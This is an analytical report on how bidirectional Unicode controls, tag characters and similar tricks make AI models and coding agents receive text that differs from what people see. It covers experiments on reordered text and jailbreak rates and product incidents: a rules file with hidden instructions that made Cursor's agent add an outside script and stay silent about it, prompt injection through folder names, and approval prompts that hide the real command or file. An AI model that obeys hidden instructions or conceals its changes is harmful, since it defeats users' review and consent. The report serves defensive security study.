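What a model receives depends on the software around it as well as on the tokeniser. Li and colleagues posted their 130 characters on GitHub, Wikipedia, Reddit and LinkedIn, and recovered all of them by copying and pasting. In the page source, however, Reddit had replaced all 130 with visible codes, and LinkedIn had replaced 105. A program that collects the source without decoding it would therefore pass on ordinary letters and digits in place of the control.

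They also asked three free chatbots to repeat text with an invisible character between the letters A and B. DeepSeek and Le Chat reproduced all 130 characters when the text was part of the message. ChatGPT reproduced 32, or 33 if they uploaded the text as a file. The 97 characters missing from the file test match the number of tag characters that Unicode has assigned, so ChatGPT may have lost only those and kept the direction controls, but the totals cannot confirm this. The test also cannot show whether the interface deleted characters before the model received the message, the model failed to copy them, or the interface deleted them from the answer.

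### Four cases

Whether a person or a model gets the misleading version depends on what the author has hidden and how the text travels:

| Case | The person sees | The model receives or writes | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Trojan Source line, sent as text | The false program | The program that the compiler builds | The person |
| A sentence stored backwards inside an override, sent as text | A normal sentence | Reversed letters | The model |
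| A screenshot of either one | Displayed order | Displayed order | Both, if it shows the code; neither, if it shows the sentence |
| An answer from the model that contains controls | Displayed order | Stored order | The person |

#### A Trojan Source line

The Python early return from the earlier section shows what happens when a person and a model review the same code:

```
Stored:               then [RLI]''' ;return
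With RLI deleted:     then ''' ;return
Reviewer's screen:    then return; '''
```

A model that receives the line as text gets the characters in their stored order, so the instruction "return" falls outside the description, as it does for the Python interpreter. Deleting the direction control beforehand does not change what the program does, but it removes the clearest sign of an attack. The Unicode Consortium says in its standard on source code that readers should be able to determine some properties of the underlying text by looking at it. A reviewer looking at this line cannot see that "return" is outside the description.

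If the reviewer asks why the account balance never changes, the model may correctly identify the cause as a "return" instruction that the reviewer sees only as part of a comment. The reviewer could easily conclude that the model is wrong. The model may also make a real mistake if it relies on the description of the function as subtracting money instead of following the code. In the C example, the stored comment contains the words "if (isAdmin)", which look like a security check even though the compiler skips them.

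#### A sentence stored backwards

The spam email that stored "Dear customer" as "[RLO]remotsuc raeD" has the opposite effect. The recipient sees a normal greeting, while a model gets reversed letters. A tokeniser usually has a single token for a common word such as "customer", but must split "remotsuc" into less familiar fragments. No letters are lost, so the model may still work out the sentence, but with more difficulty than the recipient.

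Deleting the controls does not restore the readable order. BERT's cleaning turns the greeting into "remotsuc raeD" and removes the RLO that showed the letters were meant to be reversed. To repair the text, a program would have to reverse the letters before deleting the override. It could not put all text into displayed order, because that would damage ordinary Hebrew, where the word *shalom*, for example, would begin with its last letter.

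Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, used this method to alter program code before asking OpenAI's models about it. They reversed the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of each piece of code and placed RLO at both ends of the reversed part. They say that a person would see exactly the original code, but the Unicode rules do not support this if their software worked as they describe. A second RLO opens another override instead of closing the first:

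```
Stored:     [RLO]cba[RLO]def
Displayed:  fedabc

Stored:     [RLO]cba[PDF]def
Displayed:  abcdef
```

If a program reverses several lines of code as one string, the last line also comes first on the screen, because the bidirectional algorithm reorders each line separately. These problems weaken the claim that a reviewer would notice nothing, but the models still received the reversed code.

Nested isolates can produce a mismatch without any backwards words:

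```
Stored:                [RLI][LRI]Anna[PDI] [LRI]owes[PDI] [LRI]Ben[PDI][PDI]
Displayed:             Ben owes Anna
Controls deleted:      Anna owes Ben
```

This is more dangerous than reversed letters because, once a program has deleted the controls, the model receives a sensible sentence that means the opposite of what the person saw, with no sign of the difference.

Markup on a web page, such as HTML's bdo element, can cause the same problem. The Unicode Consortium treats bdo as equivalent to an override inside an isolate. A tool that extracts only the letters gives the model backwards text with no sign of an override.

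#### Screenshots and PDFs

Sending a model a screenshot solves the problem of the backwards greeting, because the image shows "Dear customer". But screenshots make code review worse, because an image of a Trojan Source line shows only the false program. A model asked for a second opinion on a screenshot of suspicious code therefore sees only what the attacker wanted reviewers to see.

The image may also show a different order from the one that another person saw in a different program or window.

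A PDF may reach a model as images of its pages, as extracted text, or as both. Extraction is likely to lose the controls. Li and colleagues made a PDF with their 130 characters and recovered only 20 of them when it used the font DejaVu Sans, and two when it used Helvetica. They then tried copying the 20 characters from common PDF viewers:

| Viewer | Characters recovered, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evince | 20 |
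| Gmail's built-in viewer | 20 |
| Chrome | 19 |
| Acrobat Reader | 6 |
| Firefox | 0 |

They did not test the order of the visible letters, which depends on the program that made the PDF and the one that extracts the text. If the letters come out in stored order, the model gets the same text as if the controls had been deleted. A model that receives both the page image and the extracted text could compare them and find a difference even without the controls.

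#### Controls in the model's answer

Models can also write direction controls. The chatbot tests showed this for the nine controls that Li and colleagues included. A model with a byte-level tokeniser can produce RLO in the same way, since RLO differs from LRO only in its last byte. Isolates can be useful in a model's output, for instance around an English product name in a Hebrew sentence. A model may also copy a control from the text that a user asked about.

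Suppose a user asks about the disguised file from the earlier section, and the model correctly answers that it is a program. If the model copies the name with its unclosed RLO, the rest of the sentence is reversed too:

```
Written by the model:  The file ann[RLO]fdp.exe is a program.
Displayed:             The file ann.margorp a si exe.pdf
```

The warning becomes unreadable, as Gmail's did when Krebs tried to send such a file. An isolate around the name keeps the rest of the sentence in order, but the user sees "The file annexe.pdf is a program," where the name is still misleading. The answer is clear only if the model writes the control visibly, as "[RLO]" or as a code point.

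The mismatch can continue into the next message, because chat software normally sends the model its earlier answers as stored text, not as the user saw them. If the user complains that the sentence is backwards, the copy sent to the model still has it in the right order.

### Receiving the text and noticing the mismatch

If the controls are still in the stored text, a model that receives it has enough information to work out how the text is displayed, but it may not do so. To explain the disguised file name, the model has to identify RLO from its tokens and associate it with reversing the characters that follow. It then has to reverse the letters one by one, although a single token may contain several. For nested isolates, it also has to track the levels. Finally, it has to judge that the user would want to know.

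Li and colleagues' chatbot tests reveal very little about whether a model associates direction controls with their effect on the screen, because a model can copy a character without making that association. In their main experiment, they trained two open models, LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on documents that contained repeated sequences of invisible characters. When they later gave a model the beginning of a sequence, it often produced the rest, and their method detected 96.7 per cent of the marked collections without a false positive. The models had learned the characters as a pattern, but the experiment excluded all direction controls and did not require the models to know how a line would appear.

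Training data probably contains many direction controls. Li and colleagues rebuilt six systems that prepare text for training, including those for the public datasets C4 and FineWeb. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the sixth removed seven, none of them a direction control. Some of the systems may still reject a whole document, though, because invisible characters lower its quality score. If training data resembles the code that GitHub searched on behalf of Boucher and Anderson, most of the controls in it are harmless. Such text gives a model many examples of controls that need no comment and few of someone explaining that the displayed order is false.

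The correct answer also depends on whether a question is about the stored name ("What type of file is this?") or the displayed one ("What does this name look like on my screen?"). A model could answer the first question correctly for "ann[RLO]fdp.exe" without telling the user that the displayed name ends in ".pdf".

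## Experiments on language models

Researchers have mostly tested text that looks normal to a person but reaches the model with its letters in a different order. Such text has disrupted translation systems, content filters, search chatbots and GPT models. The cause is less clear, because most of the experiments reorder the letters and add invisible characters at the same time.

### Swapping two letters

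Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested eight language systems a few months before the disclosure of the Trojan Source attack. They divided their changes to the text into four classes:

- invisible characters, such as the zero-width space
- homoglyphs
- reorderings, which use direction controls
- deletions, in which a backspace character hides the character before it

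Their simplest example of reordering is a sentence that they gave to an English–French translation system:

```
Stored:     Send money to account [RLO]4321
Displayed:  Send money to account 1234
```

The system translated the stored text correctly, so the French sentence contained account number 4321. But someone who checked the English sentence on screen before sending the French one would have sent the wrong account number.

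For their main experiments, Boucher and colleagues used a method that swaps two neighbouring characters:

```
Stored:     [LRO][LRI][RLO][LRI]b[PDI][LRI]a[PDI][PDF][PDI][PDF]
Displayed:  ab
```

This is a small version of isolate shuffling. In an English paragraph, the RLO opens a right-to-left span at level 5, and each letter is in its own left-to-right block at level 6. Rule L2 swaps the blocks, so "a" appears before "b". The outer controls separate the pair from the rest of the line. Under the Unicode rules, the six controls in "[RLI][LRI]b[PDI][LRI]a[PDI][PDI]" would be enough to display "ab".

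Their program can nest such swaps to produce 2ⁿ⁻¹ different stored versions of an n-character string that all look the same. A ten-letter word has 512 versions. They tested the method in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based.

The experiments used a search method called differential evolution to decide where to put the changes. It needs only the system's output, so it also works on commercial services. The search starts with 32 random sets of positions. It then combines them into new sets, tries each on the system, and keeps a new set if it does at least as much damage as the old one. After at most ten rounds, it returns the most damaging version found. The results therefore show the worst damage a search could find with several hundred attempts per sentence, and a swap in a random place would usually do less.

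They allowed between zero and five changes per sentence and tested five tasks:

| Task | System | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Translating English into French | Facebook's Fairseq model | 500 |
| Translating English into French | Google Translate and Microsoft Azure | 20 for each service |
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Google's Perspective | 50 |
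| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it | Facebook's version of RoBERTa | 500, or 100 when aiming for a particular answer |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | A BERT model | 500 |
| Recognising emotions | A DistilBERT model | 500 |

Reordering worsened the results on all eight systems, and more swaps worsened them further. On Fairseq, it changed the translations more than any other class of attack. It was also the most effective class in the search for sentences that took the model a long time to process.

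Part of this lead may come from how Boucher and colleagues counted changes. They counted a swap, which adds ten direction controls, as one change, the same as a single zero-width space. Five swaps therefore add 50 invisible characters to a sentence, while five zero-width spaces add five. Longer input usually takes longer to process, whatever order its letters are in.

The paper's graphs show reordering separately, but most of the percentages in its text are for whichever type of change worked best. With five changes, the most successful type produced the attacker's chosen label in 90.2 per cent of cases for the BERT model, 80.0 per cent for RoBERTa and 79.2 per cent for DistilBERT. These figures need to be compared with the success rate on unchanged text. For RoBERTa, that rate would be about a third, because the model had three possible answers and the attacker aimed for each in turn. For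 the BERT model, an attempt counted as a success if even one token in the output had the chosen label.

### An accidental control

Three of the systems in *Bad Characters* help to separate the effect of the reordered letters from that of the controls. Reordering affected IBM's classifier, the BERT model and the DistilBERT model, but zero-width characters did not. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained zero-width characters or that the tokeniser may ignore them. They think the second explanation is more likely for IBM's classifier.

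The second explanation fits BERT, whose tokeniser by default deletes zero-width characters and direction controls in the same step. If these models used the default setting, they received each reordered sentence with two letters swapped and no controls, so the swapped letters were enough to cause the errors.

A swap of this kind is a typing error that the reader cannot see. Earlier researchers had already found that ordinary misspellings confuse translation systems and classifiers, so direction controls can help an attacker just by hiding the misspelling from people, even if the controls have no special effect on the model.

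This explanation does not cover Fairseq or RoBERTa. RoBERTa's byte-level tokeniser passes direction controls to the model, and Boucher and colleagues expected Fairseq to treat each control as an unknown symbol. In those systems, both the letters and the controls could have harmed performance.

### Search engines and their chatbots

In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested a different use of the same four classes. They imagined someone who publishes false claims about a drug, alters the stored form of its name on every page, and spreads the altered name on social media. Anyone who copies that name into a search engine sees a normal word in the search box, but the engine searches for the altered form and finds mainly the false pages.

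To test this, they made a copy of Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in easy English, with several altered versions of each article. For reordering, they reversed the text and put it inside an RLO. They used 100 random articles for Google and Bing, which took a long time to index the site and never indexed all of it. For Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine they ran themselves, they used all of the roughly 224,000 articles.

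They also gave article titles to Bing's chatbot, which used GPT-4, and to Google's chatbot Bard. Each title went into a new chat. They compared the web pages that the chatbot cited, and the text of its answer, with its response to the normal title. The table shows the change in each measure relative to unaltered text:

| Test | Reversed text in an RLO | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
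| Google failed to find an altered page by its normal title | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bing failed to find an altered page by its normal title | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| Elasticsearch failed to find an altered page by its normal title | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Google gave different results for an altered question | 99% | 77% | 68% |
| Bing gave different results for an altered question | 98% | 88% | 87% |
| Bing's chatbot cited different pages | 100% | 93% | 23% |
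| Bard cited different pages | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Bing's chatbot gave a different answer | 92% | 85% | 30% |
| Bard gave a different answer | 94% | 88% | 61% |

The rows on altered questions come from a separate test on the ordinary web, which used 100 questions with nine changes each. Just three direction-control changes were enough to replace about nine tenths of Google's results. For such questions, Bing repeatedly returned malformed pages whose titles were single letters separated by hyphens or spaces, including one whose address spells English words backwards.

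The second half of the attack also worked. On Bing and Elasticsearch, searching for a reversed title found the reversed page about as often as searching for the normal title found the normal page. On Google, reversed searches succeeded considerably more often than normal ones, probably because Google treated the normal page and some altered versions as duplicates and listed only one of them.

In the chatbot results, the order of the letters probably mattered more than the presence of invisible characters. Reversed titles inside an override changed all of the citations, while titles with a zero-width space between every two letters changed about a quarter to a third, even though they contained many more invisible characters.

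However, the results do not show that the language models misinterpreted the titles. Both chatbots relied on web search, and Bing's ordinary search engine already returned different pages for reordered text, so a model could have processed the title correctly and still received the wrong pages. Boucher and colleagues also measured whether the answer changed, not whether it was wrong, so they would have counted an answer as disrupted even if it had correctly stated that the title was stored backwards.

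They found a similar result with Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which recognised none of 50 quotations after they had altered them, whether by reordering or by any other class of change they tried. They did not test reordering on software that summarises articles, because a summary might not keep the control characters in the right order and they could not be sure of cleaning it properly.

### Reversed code

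Wen and colleagues gave three of OpenAI's models the partly reversed code described in the previous section.

The programs were JavaScript solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Wen and colleagues used 300 programs, each with a description of the exercise, and asked the model whether the program matched the description. It had to answer with a single word, yes or no. They report the result for reordering separately from those for invisible characters, deletions and homoglyphs. The table shows the percentage of answers that they counted as correct:

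| Share of the program reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 72.67 | 46.33 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 54.67 | 36.33 | 0 |
| 60% | 47.33 | 34.33 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 27.67 | 26.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 16.33 | 22.00 | 2.33 |

Every program in the test matched its description, so the correct answer was always yes. A model could have scored 100 per cent by always answering yes without reading any code, so the perfect scores on unaltered programs do not prove that the models understood them. Nor do these figures show that GPT-4o was much worse than the older models at reading reversed code, since a model that answered no to anything strange would have scored zero on the reversed programs. To test understanding, Wen and colleagues would have needed to include some programs with the wrong description.

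There is also a good argument that "no" was the right answer. A JavaScript program does not run if even a fifth of its stored text is reversed, so it does not solve the exercise. "Yes" is correct only if the question is about the program that a person would see, and the models had no instruction to answer on that basis.

This could explain why GPT-4o rejected nearly all of the altered programs, regardless of the method or the size of the change. Wen and colleagues counted 12 of the 1,500 answers in the reordering class as correct, 15 of 1,500 for invisible characters, 14 for deletions and 10 for homoglyphs. All four methods would usually stop a program from running.

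Wen and colleagues instead infer that OpenAI had added "deterministic guardrails" that detect special characters and force a negative answer. They acknowledge that their design cannot show why GPT-4o answered no, and warn against concluding that the older models understood altered code better. A one-word answer gives a model no room to explain that the code contains an RLO or that part of it is backwards.

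The GPT-3.5 results are easier to interpret, because these models answered yes less often as the change grew. The two models answered yes to 47.67 and 56.67 per cent of the questions when Wen and colleagues put an invisible character after every character of the program. The figures fell to 16.33 and 22.00 per cent when the researchers reversed the whole program and added only two controls. As with the chatbots, the order of the letters seems to have mattered more than the number of invisible characters.

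The study's second measure, confidence, adds little for GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, after subtracting 100 points for each incorrect answer. The average for unaltered programs was 80.92. With 40 per cent of the code reversed, GPT-4o incorrectly answered "no" every time, and the average fell to −19.08. That drop of exactly 100 points reflects only the penalty for incorrect answers.

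### Overrides and refusals

Direction controls might also help people get past a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, tested this on seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The study disguised ten harmful requests in 15 ways, with up to five versions of each disguise, producing more than 2,800 attempts.

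Sarabamoun counted an attempt as successful if the model broke its safety rules or followed the attacker's instructions in spite of them. A program made most of these decisions with keyword lists, toxicity scores and similar methods, and a person checked the doubtful cases. Four of the results were:

| Disguise | Successful attempts, all models together |
|---|---|
| Bidirectional overrides | 52.8% |
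| Zero-width characters | 54.2% |
| Letters from other alphabets | 58.7% |
| Changing the order of characters | 64.9% |

Sarabamoun lists the last disguise separately from the overrides, as a change to the structure of the text.

The figure for overrides, 52.8 per cent, covers all seven models. For individual models, Sarabamoun gives only a combined result for several kinds of Unicode control characters, including zero-width and tag characters. These results range from 4 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b to 84 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Any one model could therefore have been much more or less vulnerable to overrides than the seven were overall.

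There were also fairly few override attempts, all variations on the same ten requests. Seven models, ten requests and five versions give a maximum of 350 attempts, but the number was closer to 190 if the 15 disguises had equal shares of the total.

The main problem is that Sarabamoun does not report how often the models complied with the same requests in plain text. Mistral 7B, for example, complied with 76 to 92 per cent of attempts across all four families of disguise. A model with weak safety training would produce a similar result, because it would comply with many of the requests even undisguised. The overrides had almost no effect if the models already complied with half of the plain requests, but a large effect if they refused nearly all of them.

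The study describes the override attack as using RLO and LRO to make text visually deceptive, but does not specify whether it also reversed the stored letters. If it only inserted the controls, the models received a readable request with one or two extra characters, while a person reading the screen would have seen the letters reordered.

Sarabamoun suggests that the override attacks succeeded because the systems did not normalise Unicode properly. This can only be part of the explanation, because the standard normalisation forms NFC and NFKC leave direction controls in the text.

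### What other tests leave out

Researchers can test reordering with TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models that includes all four classes from *Bad Characters* and the search method. Tests of "invisible Unicode" do not always cover direction controls. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) lists only zero-width characters and emoji as its Unicode methods, and the training experiment by Li and colleagues also left out direction controls.

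Other studies include direction controls but do not measure their effect separately. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) covers attacks on systems that check claims against written evidence. It treats homoglyphs, invisible characters, direction controls and deletions as a single attack, which usually altered the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs. The combined result does not show how much of the damage came from reordering the text.

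None of the experiments in this section gave a model a Trojan Source program. The reversed programs that Wen and colleagues used are a poor substitute because, as stored, they do not work and look strange from the first line, whereas a Trojan Source program is also readable in its stored order. A model could reject all reversed code and still miss a Trojan Source program, or struggle with reversed words and still follow one correctly.

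The models are also old. The chatbots in *Boosting Big Brother* date from 2023, the GPT models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest of the open models from 2025. Newer models may read reversed text better, or the software around them may clean the text differently before they receive it. Results changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so a result for one generation is weak evidence about the next.

### Separating the controls from the letters

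A better experiment would give each model four versions of the same text:

| Version | Stored | Displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dear customer | Dear customer |
| Controls only | [LRO]Dear customer[PDF] | Dear customer |
| Reversed letters only | remotsuc raeD | remotsuc raeD |
| Both | [RLO]remotsuc raeD[PDF] | Dear customer |

In an English paragraph, LRO and PDF don't change the order in which this text is displayed, so the "controls only" version tests whether invisible characters alone disturb the model. The "reversed letters only" version tests how well the model reads backwards text. If the model does better with both changes than with reversed letters alone, it is probably using the RLO as a sign to read the text backwards. If it does worse, the RLO is adding to the confusion.

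The studies described above generally compare the original only with the version that has both changes. Sarabamoun reports no result for the original. Some models in *Bad Characters* seem to have deleted the controls, which accidentally provided the closest thing to a test of reversed or swapped letters alone.

The same approach works for the ten-control swap. Replacing its RLO with an LRO, and storing the letters in their normal order, gives text with the same number of controls and the same appearance:

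```
Swapped:     [LRO][LRI][RLO][LRI]b[PDI][LRI]a[PDI][PDF][PDI][PDF]
Not swapped: [LRO][LRI][LRO][LRI]a[PDI][LRI]b[PDI][PDF][PDI][PDF]
Displayed:   ab
```

Comparing these two would show how much of the damage and of the extra processing time comes from the longer input. The researchers would also have to check that the control characters reach the model.

Tests of code review need a different set of files. The Python program with the early return, which appears to reduce a balance of 100 to 50, could be the starting point:

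| Version | Correct final balance | Should the model give a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| The Trojan Source program | 100 | Yes |
| The same program with the direction control deleted | 100 | Yes, because the function returns before the subtraction |
| A normal program that looks like the Trojan Source program | 50 | No |
| A normal program with a properly closed isolate around a Hebrew name | 50 | No |

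A model could not score well by always giving the same balance or by calling every direction control character an attack. The second version would show whether the model had traced the code or only detected the invisible character. The researchers could also ask the model what a reviewer would see on screen and score that answer separately.

The studies also lack human results for comparison. Wen and colleagues cite a survey in which 378 people judged other attacks on text and often noticed them, but they did not show their own altered programs to anyone. People could be tested on reordering in two ways. Showing them the text on screen would test whether the change is invisible, including any odd colours or cursor movements in a code editor. Giving them the reversed letters without an override would test how hard the text is to read in its stored order. Comparing a model's score on the reversed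 letters with a person's score on the displayed text would not show which reads better.

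## Reports from deployed AI assistants and coding agents

Direction controls rarely appear in published reports about AI products. One security company lists them among its methods, one advisory describes them as dangerous in a folder name, and one software fix happens to cover them. None of the three shows that reordered text misled an assistant or its user.

Most other reports concern different ways to display text that doesn't match what an assistant receives or acts on. They are still relevant because a company that has decided whether a deceptive font or a shortened prompt is a security flaw would probably decide the same way about reordered text.

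Much of the evidence comes from security companies, some of which sell protection against the attacks they describe. They usually present one successful demonstration without saying how many attempts failed, so their reports show that an attack can work but not how often it does.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described an attack that his company, Pillar Security, calls the Rules File Backdoor. Cursor and GitHub Copilot are AI tools that write and edit code. A rules file gives such a tool standing instructions, such as which coding style to follow. Teams keep these files with their code, and developers share them on public websites, so one person's file can end up in many projects.

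Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that looked harmless on screen but contained further instructions in invisible characters. These instructions were to add a script from an outside website, supposedly as a security requirement, and not to mention it. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it added the script and did not mention it in its reply. A video shows the same attack on GitHub Copilot. The researchers also found that the characters were invisible to someone reviewing a pull request on GitHub.

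Karliner lists "zero-width joiners, bidirectional text markers, and other invisible characters" as ways to hide instructions, but he does not give the code points used in the demonstration. They were probably tag characters, because his only two references are an encyclopedia article on tag characters and an article about a tool that hides text in them. On Pillar's page, the title of the second article contains a short instruction to AI readers hidden in tag characters, apparently as a joke.

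The method also suggests that the attack used tag characters. According to Karliner, the invisible characters encoded the entire set of instructions. Direction controls cannot do this by reordering text, because the letters stay visible. Tag characters include an invisible copy of every printable ASCII character, so they can spell out a whole message. Someone could invent a code in which LRM and RLM stand for 0 and 1, but the model would have to decode it, and the attack would not depend on the order of the displayed text.

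Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that position two days later, after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) announced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text and referred readers to Pillar's report.

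GitHub's first answer is reasonable for the finished web page, where a careful reviewer could have seen the added script, but less so for the rules file, because the person who accepted it could not read the hidden instructions on screen.

### A folder name in a prompt

OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, is the advisory that mentions direction controls. OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. Before version 2026.2.15, it did not clean the name of its working folder before copying it into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. An attacker who could get OpenClaw to run in a folder whose name they chose could therefore add instructions to the prompt. Tenable's *CVE-2026-27001* rates the flaw as high severity.

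OSV gives newlines and "Unicode bidi/zero-width markers" as examples of the dangerous characters. A newline could end the line containing the folder name, making the rest of the name look like a separate instruction. A direction control does not start a new line in the text the model receives, so it is harder to see how it could do this. It would be more useful for making the folder's name look normal to the user, but the advisory does not describe such a disguise or any attack on a real user.

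OpenClaw now removes all control and format characters, including all twelve direction controls, from the path before it enters a prompt. As with BERT's text cleaning, a name stored backwards inside an override would stay backwards after the override is removed.

### Approval prompts that show the wrong thing

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user's approval is a safeguard only if the prompt shows what the agent will do. Direction controls could break that connection, as the disguised file name from earlier sections shows when it appears in a command:

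```
Stored command:                open ann[RLO]fdp.exe
Prompt that obeys the RLO:     open annexe.pdf
Prompt with visible codes:     open ann\u{202E}fdp.exe
```

OpenClaw's prompt now shows a visible code in place of every character that Unicode classes as a format character, while the stored command stays the same, according to *Security*, a record of changes to the program. The developers' note mentions only "zero-width command text", and their tests use a zero-width space, so they may have covered direction controls without having them in mind.

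OpenClaw's prompts have misrepresented commands in several other ways that don't involve direction controls. The cases in the table come from Mondoo's *CVE-2026-26320*, OSV's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection*, and two GitLab advisories, *OpenClaw* (2026) from March and a later one from July.

| Cause | What the user saw | What could happen after approval | Source |
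|---|---|---|---|
| A long message in a link | The first 240 characters | OpenClaw acted on the whole message | Mondoo |
| A space at the end of a program's name | The name without the space | A different program ran | GitLab, March |
| Terminal control codes in a tool's title | Text that the tool's author could falsify | The user approved something other than the displayed request | OSV |
| A very long command | The beginning of the command | The hidden remainder also ran | GitLab, July |

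The terminal codes are the most similar of these to direction controls. Both are invisible and change how other text appears, but the terminal codes do so by instructing the terminal to move its cursor, change colours or erase text.

The problem also affects assistants other than OpenClaw. In July 2026 the security company Wiz published GhostApproval, an attack that worked on six coding assistants. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) explains that the attack uses a symbolic link, a file name that leads to another file. The agent asks to edit what looks like a project's settings, but the edit changes a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Code identified the real file in its reasoning, but its approval prompt named only the harmless one. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before displaying its approval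 buttons, and Augment showed no prompt at all. There was no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* describes research in which text planted in an agent's input made dangerous commands look safe in the confirmation dialog. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) used tag characters to hide text in the description of an outside tool. The text did not appear on a simulated approval screen but still reached the model.

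These cases make it plausible that some approval prompts would also display a reordered command, but they do not test it.

### A web page with a deceptive font

LayerX, a browser security company, produced a similar mismatch with a font. A font normally draws the shape of an h for a stored h, but its designer can assign a different shape to each letter. LayerX made a font that displayed a block of apparent gibberish as readable instructions, and displayed the ordinary text on the page, a story based on a video game, as gibberish. The page's style rules also shrank the story to one pixel and gave it the colour of the background.

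A visitor therefore saw instructions that, if followed, would have given an attacker control of their computer, while an assistant that read the page's code saw a harmless story and a block of meaningless characters. In December 2025, LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, whether the page was safe. None detected the threat, even when the researchers designed questions to help them find it, and many encouraged the user to follow the instructions.

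LayerX used a font instead of direction controls. This method is more powerful than reordering because a font can display every letter as a different one. It also leaves less evidence in the text than an override does, because the letter mapping for LayerX's page was in a separate font file.

LayerX tested eleven assistants that fetch a page's code without displaying the page, and all eleven failed, so the weakness was common among such assistants at the time. A model given a screenshot would have received the dangerous instructions in readable form. LayerX used only one page, so the result is not a failure rate for deceptive pages in general. The assistants may also have changed since.

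### Tag characters in mass phishing

Microsoft (2026) searched emails for tag characters to find hidden instructions to AI systems, and found a large campaign. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, most of them offers of business loans and credit. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million messages, fell almost to zero at weekends, and dropped sharply after 15 May.

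The messages that Microsoft examined contained no instructions for an AI assistant. The sender had put an invisible tag character inside words that a spam filter might look for:

```
Stored:     fun[TAG SPACE]ding
Displayed:  funding
```

This has the same purpose as the "Dear customer" email, but the letters stay in their original order, so it is not bidirectional reordering.

Microsoft is unusual in giving numbers, but they are counts of messages that matched a pattern, not of people who fell for them. Microsoft also says its products flagged over 99 per cent of the messages by methods that did not depend on detecting the tag characters, such as checking the sender's reputation.

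Before the campaign, most of the matches remaining after Microsoft excluded the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use tag characters legitimately, were harmless. They came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers testing or forwarding examples. This suggests that hidden instructions in tag characters were rare in the email Microsoft monitored, at a time when security researchers were often writing about them. Microsoft did not count direction controls.

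### Social engineering or a security flaw

Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful, as opposed to breaking into a system. Several companies rejected LayerX's report on the ground that it described social engineering, and others gave related reasons:

| Company | Response to LayerX |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fully addressed the problem |
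| Google | Gave it high priority, then closed it in January 2026 as "overly reliant on social engineering" |
| Anthropic | Out of scope, as social engineering and as a problem with the content of a model's responses |
| OpenAI | Out of scope, without the required impact |
| Perplexity | A known limitation of language models, not a security vulnerability |
| xAI | Out of scope, because people should report problems with models elsewhere |
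| Dia | Out of scope unless the assistant itself leaks a user's data or acts without permission |

Perplexity gave the fullest argument. It said that the user has to run the commands by hand, like someone who follows bad advice from any website, and that the attacker never gains access to Perplexity's servers or, through them, to anyone's data.

LayerX replies that users expect protection the companies do not provide. In its example, the user asks the assistant about a page because they are already suspicious. If the assistant wrongly says the page is safe, the attacker benefits from the assistant's reputation. LayerX wants assistants to stop calling a page safe when they cannot display it. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) acknowledges that the attack relies heavily on social engineering, but notes that such tactics are very effective.

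Both sides can be right, because the attack depends on deceiving a person and the assistant's answer is still wrong. The companies were also deciding what belongs in a programme for reporting security flaws, which is a narrower question than whether the assistant should improve. But a company that leaves the problem out of that programme needs another way to get it fixed.

The argument from social engineering is weaker when the agent carries out the harmful action. Anthropic told Wiz that GhostApproval was "outside our threat model" because the user had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It also said that, as part of routine work, it had added a warning about symbolic links to Claude Code before Wiz's private report. Wiz replied that the developer approved an edit they could not see, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding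 Assistants*. Wiz's argument is stronger, because a developer who sees a harmless file name and approves the edit has not given informed consent to changing a different file.

Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed GhostApproval. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had no fix when Wiz published its findings. Google had closed LayerX's report and Cursor had rejected Pillar's, so both companies took a misleading display more seriously when it appeared in an approval request. OpenClaw's developers also fixed the 240-character preview, although Mondoo describes that flaw as "social-engineering mediated".

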